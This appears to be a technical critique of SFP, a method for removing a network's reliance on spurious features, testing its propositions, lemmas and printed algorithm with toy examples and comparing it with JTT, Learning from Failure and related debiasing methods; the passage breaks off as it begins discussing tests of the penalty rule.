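A small linear model can meet every assumption of the account and still contradict the formula. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two inputs, shape and colour. Shape always equals y. Colour equals √3·y in the bias-aligned 70% of examples and −√3·y in the other 30%. Training minimises squared loss, and a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on colour fits every label exactly.

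Bias-aligned inputs all lie on the line through (1, √3), and bias-conflicting inputs on the line through (1, −√3). These lines meet at 60°, so FᵀG has only one singular value, 0.5. Both weights start at zero, so the starting losses are equal and ε is zero. Proposition 3 therefore predicts a gap of 0.20.

At the start, the shape weight moves the output towards the correct label at a rate of 2 on every example. The colour weight moves it at a rate of 2 × 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 2.4, towards the correct label on bias-aligned examples and away from it on bias-conflicting ones. The output therefore approaches its target at a rate of 4.4 on bias-aligned examples and moves away from it at a rate of 0.4 on bias-conflicting ones. The next table gives the losses over time for small steps, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

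| Time | Bias-aligned loss | Bias-conflicting loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Proposition 3 gives the correct sign for the gap throughout training, and the factor p_i − p_o does appear in the initial pull on the colour weight. But the predicted size is wrong for most of training. The actual gap rises to about three times the predicted value, then falls to zero because the correct weights fit both groups.

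No formula built only from p_i, p_o and FᵀG could describe this path, because F and G come from the data and stay fixed while the weights change. Wang and colleagues attach an iteration number to σ. That would make sense if X stood for hidden-layer features, which change during training, but their definitions use the training data.

Ordinary training also ends with no weight on colour in this example, which contradicts Corollary 1. The example favours ordinary training because shape predicts the label perfectly and training runs until it converges. If training stopped at time 0.2, the model would still rely partly on colour.

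Wang and colleagues (2024) plot the same two losses for real networks over about 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Under both ERM and SFP, the loss on bias-aligned examples stays below the loss on bias-conflicting ones. They take this to confirm Proposition 3, but it supports only the sign of the difference between the losses. They also report that the distance between predicted and true class probabilities on bias-conflicting examples first rises slightly and then falls steeply, and they attribute the fall to SFP. In the two-input model, the loss on bias-conflicting examples also rises at first, by about 1%, and then falls without any pruning.

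### From squared loss to cross-entropy

The networks that SFP prunes are neither linear nor trained on squared loss. Wang and colleagues defend the linear model by appealing to results on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms. But this property doesn't make them linear in their inputs. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0.

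The choice of loss matters as well. The predicted gap can never exceed p_i − p_o, apart from ε, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a confident mistake is expensive. In the earlier two-feature example, the average cross-entropy is 0.09 on bias-aligned examples and 1.40 on bias-conflicting ones. The gap of 1.31 is larger than the 0.8 that the formula allows at most for that example's 90:10 mix. And since both groups in that example span both dimensions, the formula actually predicts a gap of zero. (The example also has no weights that fit every label, so it lies outside the formula's assumptions, as many real datasets do.)

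With cross-entropy loss, learning a spurious cue can hinder the learning of an invariant one. When there are two classes, the loss scales each example's gradient by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. That probability starts at 0.5. Once colour alone has raised it to 0.95, the scaling factor is 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. This factor applies to every weight, including those that respond to shape. Researchers call this gradient starvation, because a feature learned early reduces the gradient available for learning the others.

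The strength of the effect depends on how biased the data are. Suppose colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, and the model has fully learned colour but not yet shape. It then gives the class indicated by colour a probability of p. Each bias-aligned example pulls the model towards a shape feature that is always right with strength 1 − p, and each bias-conflicting example does so with strength p. Weighted by their shares of the data, p and 1 − p, these pulls add up to 2p(1 − p), compared with 0.5 before the model learned anything.

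For a 70:30 mix, this total is 0.42, so colour barely slows the learning of shape. At 95:5, roughly the mix in Waterbirds, it is 0.095, about a fifth of the starting value. At 99.5:0.5, it is about 0.01, a fiftieth of the starting value. Starvation is therefore a much better explanation for failures on extremely biased data than for failures on SFP's version of FullColoredMNIST, where the mix is 70:30 if the two training environments are equal in size.

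In all these cases, half of the remaining pull comes from the bias-conflicting examples, which are a small minority when the bias is strong. A large network can fit so few examples by memorising each one. Their loss then falls without the network learning shape well enough to use it on new images, so the loss gap can close while the network still relies on colour.

### Features that are harder to compute

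In the linear account, colour and shape are both directions in the input, and a model can use either with a single weight. This account leaves out Arjovsky and colleagues' point that a background is often easier to detect than an object. Gradient training tends to learn easily computed functions before harder ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, can favour a spurious cue even when it predicts the label less accurately than a harder feature does.

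In the XOR problem, a standard way to study this, two inputs each equal +1 or −1 and the label is their product. Either input alone agrees with the label exactly half the time, so at the start of training, giving weight to either does not lower a linear model's loss. Suppose the data also contain a spurious cue that agrees with the label 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6. A model can use this cue with a single weight. The product of the two inputs predicts the label perfectly, but a network can use it only after its neurons have learned to combine the inputs.

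*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses this kind of problem for a network in which each neuron has a set of input weights and one output weight. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh small batch of examples at each step. The paper proves that, for training runs that satisfy a stated condition, at the end of a short early phase every neuron's weight on the spurious feature has the same sign as its initial output weight. A neuron whose output weight favours the positive class is then more active when the spurious feature indicates that class, so all the neurons push the prediction towards the class that the feature indicates.

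The length of this phase is proportional to log log d divided by the learning rate, where d is the number of inputs. Log log d grows very slowly, from about 1.9 for a thousand inputs to 2.6 for a million, so the network picks up the shortcut almost immediately even when the input is very large. This result supports SFP's starting point more firmly than Proposition 3 does, because it comes from a non-linear network and doesn't depend on the subspace formula.

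The result is less encouraging for the pruning step. It covers all the neurons, so at the end of the early phase no separate group of neurons carries the cue while the rest ignore it. Removing whole neurons at that point would shrink the network without separating the spurious feature from the invariant one. The weights on the cue may still differ greatly in size, and later training may separate the two features more cleanly into different neurons, but a pruning method that acts during training would have to wait for that separation or cause it.

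## Using the task loss to find examples dominated by spurious features

SFP's first stage uses a low loss as evidence that a training example is bias-aligned, so nobody has to label its colour or background. Wang and colleagues treat every example whose cross-entropy is at or below a threshold Δ as bias-aligned. The second stage penalises the network's responses to those examples.

### Deriving the threshold

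The mean training loss is an average of the two group losses, weighted by group size:

mean = p_i L_id + p_o L_ood = L_id + p_o(L_ood − L_id)

Proposition 3 puts the gap L_ood − L_id at (p_i − p_o)(1 − σ), if one ignores the term for initial weights. Substituting this gives

mean = L_id + p_o(p_i − p_o)(1 − σ)

The mean loss is easy to measure during training, and subtracting the last term, the offset, gives an estimate of the bias-aligned loss. For example, if p_i = 0.7, p_o = 0.3, σ = 0.5 and the mean loss is 0.90, the offset is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The threshold, which is also the estimated average loss of the bias-aligned group, is then 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. The predicted gap between the groups is 0.20, so the estimated average loss of the bias-conflicting group is 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04.

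Wang and colleagues use the mean bias-aligned loss from the previous iteration. This loss normally falls from one iteration to the next, so its previous value is an upper bound on its current one. They also derive a lower bound by assuming that ideal regularisation would reduce the loss equally on all examples. If the mean loss over all examples falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the previous bias-aligned mean was 0.84, the current bias-aligned mean should lie between 0.74 and 0.84, and SFP uses 0.84.

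SFP applies these bounds to single examples, although they are bounds on a group average. If the losses of bias-aligned examples are spread symmetrically around 0.84, half of those examples lie above the threshold. The share of bias-conflicting examples below it depends on how widely their losses vary, which the formula leaves out. If their losses are normally distributed, about 2% of bias-conflicting examples fall below 0.84 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 25% when it is 0.3.

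The offset is also small. Since p_i = 1 − p_o, the factor p_o(p_i − p_o) equals p_o(1 − 2p_o), which is at most 0.125 and is 0.045 for a 95:5 mix. Early in training, when losses are large, the rule therefore comes close to selecting every example with a below-average loss.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

In the 2022 version, Wang and colleagues present the procedure as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the training set, the proportions p_i and p_o, the unpruned network, and the average, largest and smallest loss at each iteration.

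- **Lines 1–3** set the iteration counter t to 0, initialise the weights, draw a random batch and compute its mean loss.
- **Lines 4–6** start a loop, add one to t, and record the largest, smallest and mean loss from a new forward pass.
- **Line 7** estimates σ as 1 − (L_max − L_min)/(p_i² − p_o²).
- **Line 8** sets Δ = p_o(p_i − p_o)(1 − σ).
- **Lines 9–10** go through the examples and check whether each one's loss, minus the previous iteration's mean, is below Δ.
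- **Line 11** adds a penalty f(x), based on the network's last feature maps, to the loss of each example that passes.
- **Line 12** updates the weights by backpropagation.
- **Lines 13–15** close the condition and the inner loop, and repeat until the weights converge.

Some of this looks like careless typesetting. The batch is drawn before the loop, so the algorithm as written would train on the same batch in every iteration. The update is inside the condition, so examples that fail the test would never change the weights. The problems in lines 7, 8 and 10 are harder to explain as typesetting errors.

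Line 7 rearranges Proposition 3 but replaces the gap between two group averages with the gap between the highest and lowest losses in a batch. For a 70:30 mix, p_i² − p_o² is 0.4, so the estimated singular value σ is negative whenever that gap exceeds 0.4, although a singular value can't be negative. For example, losses ranging from 0.15 to 1.75 give σ = 1 − 1.6/0.4 = −3.

Line 8 then cancels most of line 7. Since p_i² − p_o² equals p_i − p_o, substituting the estimate of σ leaves

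Δ = p_o(L_max − L_min)

The calculation no longer includes the overlap between the two groups of data, which σ was supposed to measure. In the example, Δ is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, eight times the offset derived above, and a single outlier in the batch can make it even larger.

The text selects examples whose loss is below the mean *minus* the offset, but line 10 uses the mean *plus* Δ. The table shows the effect when the losses in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the group averages are 0.84 and 1.04.

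| Rule | Selects losses below | Bias-aligned examples selected | Bias-conflicting examples selected | Bias-aligned share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, offset 0.06 | 0.84 | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| Line 10 with Δ = 0.06 | 0.96 | 66% | 39% | 79% |
| Lines 7–10, Δ = 0.48 | 1.38 | 96% | 87% | 72% |

A random selection would be 70% bias-aligned, so the algorithm as printed does little better than chance here. If only the sign were corrected, the threshold would move to 0.42 and the algorithm would select 8% of the bias-aligned examples and 2% of the others. The experiments may well have used a different rule from the printed one, but the choice of rule affects the selection too much to guess which one was used.

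A further difficulty is that Algorithm 1 uses the proportions p_i and p_o, so whoever runs it must know how much of the training set is bias-aligned. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present SFP as automatic, and in 2024 they describe Δ as a quantity that the method calculates during training. They know the proportions in FullColoredMNIST because they coloured the digits themselves. For real photographs, somebody would have to estimate them, perhaps by labelling a sample. This requires much less information than a group label for every image, but it still requires some outside information, and learning invariance without environment labels is impossible in general without such information.

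### Loss curves and confidence

The main empirical support is a plot over 30 epochs in which the average loss is always lower on bias-aligned examples than on bias-conflicting ones. Under ERM, the bias-aligned loss falls quickly while the bias-conflicting loss stays high. Wang and colleagues report that SFP makes this gap much smaller without slowing convergence or harming the bias-aligned group.

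Wang and colleagues conclude in the 2023 version that SFP can filter out bias-conflicting examples by their task loss. Two average curves can't establish this, because they could be the same distance apart whether 2% or 25% of the bias-conflicting examples fell below the threshold. None of the three versions reports how often the selection is correct, though this would have been simple to check because all three use training data with known groups.

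When SFP's penalty narrows the gap, the loss becomes a worse guide to which examples are bias-aligned, so the selection deteriorates. The 2022 version tries to allow for this by moving σ to the next larger singular value after each round of pruning, which shrinks the offset. This moves the threshold but can't restore the lost separation.

The 2024 version adds a test of confidence that compares the network's largest logit (the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability) with the others for each example. The differences are larger for bias-aligned examples, which means that the network is more certain about them. The plot contains only two bias-aligned and two bias-conflicting examples, which can illustrate the idea but are too few to show how reliably confidence separates the groups.

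### Learning from Failure

Most other methods instead look for the bias-conflicting minority among the high-loss examples and give it more weight.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first asked when the loss can help find examples dominated by spurious features. They trained networks on coloured digits, with 99% of the training images bias-aligned, and tested them on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When colour was the target and the digit was the misleading cue, the network scored 99.97%, almost the same as after unbiased training. They call harmful biases malignant and harmless ones benign, and argue that a bias is malignant when the cue is easier to learn than the target.

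The loss curves differ in the same way. With a malignant bias, the bias-aligned loss drops quickly to near zero, while the bias-conflicting loss rises before falling later. With a benign bias, the two curves are almost identical. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found this asymmetry in medical images too. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, but a network trained to identify the source hardly used the patient's health.

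Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to become as biased as possible, and for this it uses generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

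W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased)

where the two terms are the example's losses under the two networks. If these are 2.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.5, it is 0.09. On coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned images, this raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

The method has an advantage over SFP because its signal comes from a separate network. The second network can stop relying on colour without making the first network's losses less informative.

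### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). They train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, collect the training examples it misclassifies into an "error set", and then train a second network with those examples heavily upweighted. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, which uses every group label.

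Unlike the SFP papers, they report which groups the selected examples came from. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group. These made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. On MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task in which negation words are the spurious cue, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, about twice its share of the data.

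The published enrichment figures imply that a little over half of the rest of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the images. So a high loss here is partly due to a rare label and not a missing cue. The waterbirds on water were still useful, since removing them cut worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

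A theorem in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) explains why errors should be rich in bias-conflicting examples. It assumes that the network predicts whatever the cue indicates, except with a small probability ε. Bias-aligned examples then go wrong with probability ε and bias-conflicting ones with probability 1 − ε, and Bayes' theorem gives the bias-conflicting share of all errors as

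p_o(1 − ε) / [p_o(1 − ε) + p_i ε]

For a 95:5 mix with ε = 0.05, this share is one half, about ten times the share in the data. But the assumption is strong. The JTT figures imply that the first network misclassified only about half of the bias-conflicting Waterbirds images, so it wasn't relying on the background alone.

Two other findings by Liu and colleagues are relevant to SFP. First, JTT worked well on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range, and they needed group labels on a validation set to find such settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. Second, they tried recomputing the error set while the second network was training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, but 72.1% when they updated it every 20 epochs and 77.1% every 10. SFP recomputes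 its selection at every iteration, so this result is a good reason to test it with a fixed selection, although the result may not apply to SFP because SFP penalises low-loss examples while JTT repeats high-loss ones.

### Grouping examples early, late or on held-out data

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that the majority and minority groups in a class can become separable very early in training. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs are each the sum of an invariant feature, a spurious feature and noise. In the first iterations, the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size and to how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. The network's outputs for the two groups therefore move apart, provided that the majority outnumbers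 the minority by enough to outweigh the noise. In a second phase shortly afterwards, separation depends on the spurious feature being less noisy, relative to its size, than the invariant one.

SPARE clusters the examples of each class by the network's output after one or two epochs and then samples small clusters more often. With two classes, an example's loss depends only on the difference between the two logits, so clustering by output is close to grouping by loss. With more classes, the output also shows which wrong class the network favours, which can distinguish a yellow 2 from a purple 2 when both have the same loss.

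Yang and colleagues compared SPARE with JTT on Waterbirds, where SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% and JTT 83.1%. They also tested Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no artificially added spurious feature, and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. SPARE's clusters contained 92.8% of the minority examples in this dataset, compared with 82.6% for JTT's error set. They trained this network from scratch and showed clusters from epoch 8, so what counts as early in training depends on the network and the data.

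*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) is closer to SFP because it also uses low-loss examples. Its method computes losses on held-out data, selects equal numbers of the highest- and lowest-loss examples in each class, and retrains only the last layer on them. On Waterbirds and CelebA, selecting fewer, more extreme high-loss examples increased the proportion that were bias-conflicting. The extremes are therefore the most reliable part of the loss distribution, but SFP sets its threshold near the middle, where the groups overlap most.

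In the more recent *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) argues that loss no longer distinguishes the groups once training has converged, because a large network fits nearly every example. Kumar instead blurs each training image heavily and checks whether the predicted class changes. The premise is that the network recognises bias-aligned images by a shared rule and memorises the others one by one, which makes the memorised predictions fragile. The table compares the result for Waterbirds with JTT's error set, using JTT percentages calculated from the published recall, precision and enrichment.

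| Group | Training images | In JTT's error set | Prediction changed by blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (bias-aligned) | 3,498 | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Waterbirds on water (bias-aligned) | 1,057 | 13% | 3.5% |
| Landbirds on water (bias-conflicting) | 184 | 37% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (bias-conflicting) | 56 | 88% | 69.6% |

Blurring finds 70% of the bias-conflicting images and JTT's error set contains about half, although the error set does better on the smallest group. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two results come from different training runs, and Kumar's comes from a single run on one dataset, with no figures for the loss itself.

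For SFP, the important images are those outside JTT's error set, since a low-loss rule would penalise them. About 97% of these images are bias-aligned, only slightly more than the 95% in the whole training set. The share of bias-conflicting images that fall outside the error set is a more useful figure, and it is around half.

### When a low loss means something else

Generalised cross-entropy was invented for noisy labels, where the hard examples are the mislabelled ones, so a method that gives more weight to hard examples may learn the wrong labels. SFP is safer in this respect because it does not penalise most mislabelled examples, but they still raise the mean loss. In the 70:30 example, suppose that 10% of the examples are mislabelled and have an average loss of 3.0, while the rest still average 0.90. The overall mean becomes 1.11 and the threshold 1.05, which is above the bias-conflicting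 average of 1.04. If the losses of the correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples are symmetrically distributed, SFP would now select more than half of them.

Some examples are hard or easy for reasons unrelated to the cue. A distant, blurred camel on sand may have a high loss, while a large, clear camel on grass may have a low one. SFP would then penalise the second example but not the first, even though examples like the second teach the network to recognise camels.

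If the invariant feature is as easy to learn as the spurious one, the bias is what Nam and colleagues call benign, and the loss is a weak indicator of group membership. SFP cannot detect this case. It sets its threshold relative to the mean loss, so about half of the examples fall below it whenever the losses are roughly symmetric, even in data with no spurious feature.

The formula fails late in training, once the mean loss falls below the offset. The threshold, which is the mean minus the offset, would then be negative and SFP should select nothing, but Wang and colleagues take its absolute value. With a mean of 0.02 and an offset of 0.06, the threshold becomes 0.04, twice the mean, and SFP selects most of the training set. Measuring losses on held-out data, as Ghaznavi and colleagues do, would delay this, because a network can't have memorised images it never trained on.

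### Low-loss examples also contain invariant features

Even a perfect selection would identify only examples, not the spurious features in them. A photograph of a camel on sand has a single loss, which doesn't show how much of the prediction came from the sand. This matters more for SFP, which requires choosing which responses inside the network to suppress, than for JTT or Learning from Failure, which only reweight examples and rely on training to find a better feature.

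The two-feature classifier from the start shows how awkward this can be. It has four kinds of training example:

| Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Share of training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 0.02 |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 0.49 |
| No | Yes | 8.5% | 0.95 |
| No | No | 1.5% | 3.95 |

The mean loss is 0.22, and the offset for a 90:10 mix is at most 0.08, so SFP selects only the examples in the top row. All of them are bias-aligned, so the selection is perfect by SFP's own standard, but their shape also agrees with the label. The examples that the classifier gets right because of colour and despite shape are in the second row, with losses above the threshold. Penalising everything the network responds to in the selected examples would therefore penalise shape as well as colour.

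## Removing the branches that respond to spurious features

In its second stage, SFP adds a penalty to the loss of every example that the first stage flagged as bias-aligned. The penalty grows with the size of the network's internal responses to that example. It is meant to shrink the responses to sand or colour, while the task loss on the other examples is meant to preserve the responses to shape. Wang and colleagues describe this as removing network branches, but their published training procedure does not delete any.

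### The objective in its different versions

A convolutional network applies many filters to an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position, and each map is one channel. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, the objective is

L = CE + η · (average of f(x) over flagged examples)

where CE is the average cross-entropy over all examples, f(x) stands for the last feature maps before the classifier, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The formula leaves open how to turn the many numbers in f(x) into one. Adding them up works if the maps come out of a ReLU, because none of them is then negative. Otherwise, training could lower the loss indefinitely by making some responses more and more negative. Algorithm 1 in the 2022 version adds f(x) without any η, which amounts to setting η to 1.

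In 2024, Wang and colleagues changed the objective to

L = CE + η · Σ (average of ‖fˡ(x)‖₁ over flagged examples)

where the sum runs over all layers l, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. This solves the problem with negative responses. The L1 norm also pushes a response of 0.1 down as hard as a response of 10, so it can take small responses all the way to zero.

Summing over layers can penalise early layers more than late ones. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 256 maps of 56 × 56 numbers after its first main group of layers and 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 after its last. If the average response is the same in both, the early group contributes eight times as much to the penalty. Early layers mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and edges. Penalising them may help against a colour cue, but the network also uses edges to recognise shapes. The older form doesn't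 penalise early layers for computing colour, as long as little of it reaches the classifier. The 2024 paper's ablation section doesn't compare the two forms.

### How a gate fades a channel

The squeeze-and-excitation module that computes the gates in the 2023 and 2024 versions, a design from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), works in three steps.

1. It averages each feature map over all positions, which gives one number per channel. These numbers form a vector z.
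2. It computes the gates s = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁z)), one for each channel. By default, W₁ reduces the number of values by a factor of 16 and W₂ restores it.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its gate.

If a channel's response to a flagged image is u before gating and su after it, where s is the gate, the penalty pushes s down at a rate of ηu. It therefore shrinks the gate quickly when the channel responds strongly to flagged images, and leaves it unchanged when the channel doesn't respond to them at all. The penalty also shrinks the filter weights, since smaller weights produce smaller responses.

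The gate can approach zero but never reach it, because a sigmoid is always positive. It also closes more and more slowly, because the slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is the gate's value. The slope is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is at 0.01. *Fire Together Wire Together* (2021) avoids this by rounding the sigmoid to 0 or 1, so the network can skip filters whose gates are 0.

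A squeeze-and-excitation module can't skip a filter in this way, because it needs the filter's output to compute the gate. The modules also add about 2.5 million parameters to ResNet-50, or 10%.

### One training step

A network with two channels, one for shape and one for sand, can show what happens in a single step. Its classifier adds the two gated responses, each with a weight of 1, to get the logit for "camel" against "not camel". The shape and sand responses are 1 and 2 for a camel on sand, and 1 and 0 for a camel on grass.

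1. **Forward pass.** The logits are 3 and 1, so the network gives "camel" a probability of 0.953 on sand and 0.731 on grass. The losses are 0.05 and 0.31.
2. **Flagging.** The mean loss is 0.18, and a threshold near the mean flags only the camel on sand.
3. **Penalty.** The 2024 rule sets η to 2e, where e is the L1 distance between the predicted and true class probabilities. For the flagged image e is 0.095 and η is 0.19. The penalty is 0.19 × (1 + 2) = 0.57, more than ten times the image's task loss.
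4. **Backward pass.** On the flagged image, the task loss pulls each response up with a strength of 0.047 and the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.190. Both shape and sand therefore get a net push of 0.142 downwards. On the other image, the task loss pulls shape up with a strength of 0.269, and sand gets no push because it is absent.
5. **Update.** Over the two images together, shape gets a push of 0.127 upwards and sand gets one of 0.142 downwards. The next step starts with a new forward pass and new flags.

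SFP works as intended here only because the batch contains a camel on grass. With these numbers, shape also shrinks once flagged images make up more than 65% of the data. In a 70:30 mix, flagging every bias-aligned image would exceed that threshold, but flagging half would not. In a 95:5 mix, shape would shrink even if SFP flagged only half.

Training can also reduce the penalty without removing any feature. If every response halves and the classifier's weights double, the predictions stay the same and the penalty, for a given η, halves. In the example, the penalty's effect is four times as strong as the opposing effect of the task loss when the classifier's weight is 1. Once that weight exceeds 4, the task loss has the stronger effect, for both sand and shape. Penalising large weights would limit this problem.

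The rule η = 2e also ignores the scale of the feature maps. Many networks average each final map before classifying. If the L1 norm sums all 49 positions of a 7 × 7 map instead of averaging them, the penalty is 49 times as strong relative to the task loss, so the same η can't suit both versions.

### Lemma 1 and the performance gap

According to Lemma 1, targeted sparsity makes the network's performance on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting data more similar. In symbols,

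|R(X_ood) − R(X_id)| / |R(X_ood)^sparse − R(X_id)^sparse| ≥ 1

where "sparse" marks the network after pruning. If this holds, the gap before pruning is at least as large as the gap after it.

The proof uses an SVD to split the model's response to each group into m pieces, each scaled by a singular value and by the group's share of the data. Pruning keeps all m pieces of the response to bias-conflicting data, but only the ϑ largest pieces of the response to bias-aligned data. The bias-aligned response starts out larger because that group's share of the data, p_i, is larger than the bias-conflicting group's share, p_o, so cutting it should bring the two responses closer.

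In the 2022 version, Wang and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the two responses falls from p_i/p_o to ϑp_i/(mp_o). For a 70:30 mix with half the pieces removed, the ratio would fall from 2.33 to 1.17. This estimate treats all pieces as equally large, but the method removes the smallest ones. If the singular values are 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the last two leaves 83% of their sum, and the ratio falls only to about 1.93.

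The lemma's inequality isn't true in general. Suppose the response is 1 to bias-conflicting data and 1.2 to bias-aligned data, and pruning cuts the bias-aligned response to 0.5. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, so the ratio in the lemma is 0.4. With these starting values, pruning can narrow the gap only if the bias-aligned response stays above 0.8. The proof gives the responses before and after pruning but doesn't limit how much pruning may remove.

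The definition of R also differs between the lemma, where it is the empirical risk (the average loss), and the proof, where it is the model's response to the data. A network can respond strongly and still be wrong, and a network that outputs zero for every image responds equally to both groups but classifies neither. So accuracy on bias-conflicting images may not have improved even when the ratio is above 1.

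Another problem is that deleting a channel removes its response to both groups, whereas in the proof a direction is removed from the response to only one. An input-dependent gate that closes on photographs of sand and stays open on photographs of grass could come closer to the proof, but the channel would still be in the network.

### Whether spurious directions become the weakest

Lemma 1 assumes that pruning removes the directions with the smallest singular values, the ones the model responds to least. But Proposition 2 implies that training moves fastest along the directions of the bias-aligned majority, so spurious directions should be among the strongest. In the small network above, the responses to a camel on sand are 2 for sand and 1 for shape, so pruning the weaker response would remove shape.

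Wang and colleagues try to resolve this in the introductions to both the 2022 and 2023 versions by arguing that the penalty gradually reorders the directions by how closely they relate to invariant features, after which the lowest-ranked ones drop out. Whether this happens depends on how the penalty acts.

If the L1 norm acts directly on the responses, it subtracts the same amount from each. Responses of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, then 1 and 0. Their order never changes, so the weaker response, which is to shape, disappears first.

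If it acts through the gates, the order of the two responses can change. A gated response su, where s is the gate and u is the ungated response, shrinks at a rate of ηu². Sand has twice the ungated response of shape, so its gated response shrinks four times as fast. If both gates start at 1 and we ignore the slope of the sigmoid, the two gated responses meet at 0.67, and shape is still at 0.5 when sand reaches zero.

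The gates could produce the reordering that the theory requires, but they would do the same to any feature with a strong response. If shape were the stronger feature on flagged images, it would fade first, unless the task loss on the remaining images restored it. The figures in the 2024 paper show losses, confidence, pruning rates and clusters of features, but not singular values, so the reordering remains a conjecture. Algorithm 1 doesn't truncate singular values, so the truncation in Lemma 1 is at best a model of what the penalty does.

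### Lemma 2 and the strength of the penalty

According to Lemma 2, any η below 2e reduces the learning of spurious features and preserves performance on other features. In the first two versions, e is the distance between the network's feature maps and the "true" feature maps, which are unavailable. The 2024 version uses class probabilities instead, so e can be computed for any labelled example.

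The proof takes e² as the loss. The gradient then pushes each feature up with a strength of 2e times the feature's strength in the data, and on flagged examples the penalty pushes it down with η times that strength. The proof distinguishes invariant features, spurious features and the "unknown" features of bias-conflicting data, such as grass. It requires the invariant features to get a stronger push than the unknown ones:

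2e·p_i·λ + 2e·p_o·γ − η·p_i·λ > 2e·p_o·γ′

Here λ and γ are the strengths of the invariant features in the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting data, and γ′ is the strength of the unknown features. Solving for η gives

η < 2e + 2e·p_o(γ − γ′)/(p_i·λ)

The last term is small if bias-conflicting examples are rare or if γ and γ′ are similar, so the limit on η is then roughly 2e. Wang and colleagues set η to the limit because a larger η suppresses spurious features faster.

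The inequality has no term for the spurious features, but in the same model their net push is p_i(2e − η) times their strength. The table shows both pushes for a 70:30 mix when all the strengths are 1. A negative value means the feature shrinks.

| η | Push on spurious features | Push on invariant features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40e | 2.00e |
| e | 0.70e | 1.30e |
| 2e | 0 | 0.60e |
| 2.5e | −0.35e | 0.25e |
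| 3e | −0.70e | −0.10e |

Below 2e, the network keeps learning the spurious features, only more slowly. At exactly 2e, the penalty cancels the task loss on flagged examples for every feature they contain, so these examples no longer affect training. If SFP flagged all the bias-aligned examples, it would be equivalent to training on the bias-conflicting examples alone, an extreme form of reweighting that is closer to Just Train Twice than to pruning. It would also learn invariant features more slowly. In a 95:5 mix of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, the push towards invariant features at 2e is 0.1e, a twentieth of what it is without a penalty.

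According to this model, spurious features shrink while invariant ones grow only if η is between 2e and 2e/p_i (about 2.86e for a 70:30 mix), just above the lemma's limit. The limit protects against unknown features becoming too strong, which matters if they also predict the label. This risk is small in SFP's synthetic datasets because the bias-conflicting images have random backgrounds.

In real training, unlike in the model, errors are usually larger on bias-conflicting examples, so training favours the invariant features more strongly than the table suggests. The cancellation is also no longer exact with cross-entropy. In the training step above, the penalty's effect was four times as strong as the task loss's.

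The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99 for the correct class, e is 0.02 and η is 0.04. The penalty therefore does very little to change a network that already uses the sand to classify the flagged camels confidently.

### Testing the rule for η

Wang and colleagues tested the rule by adding five different offsets to 2e.
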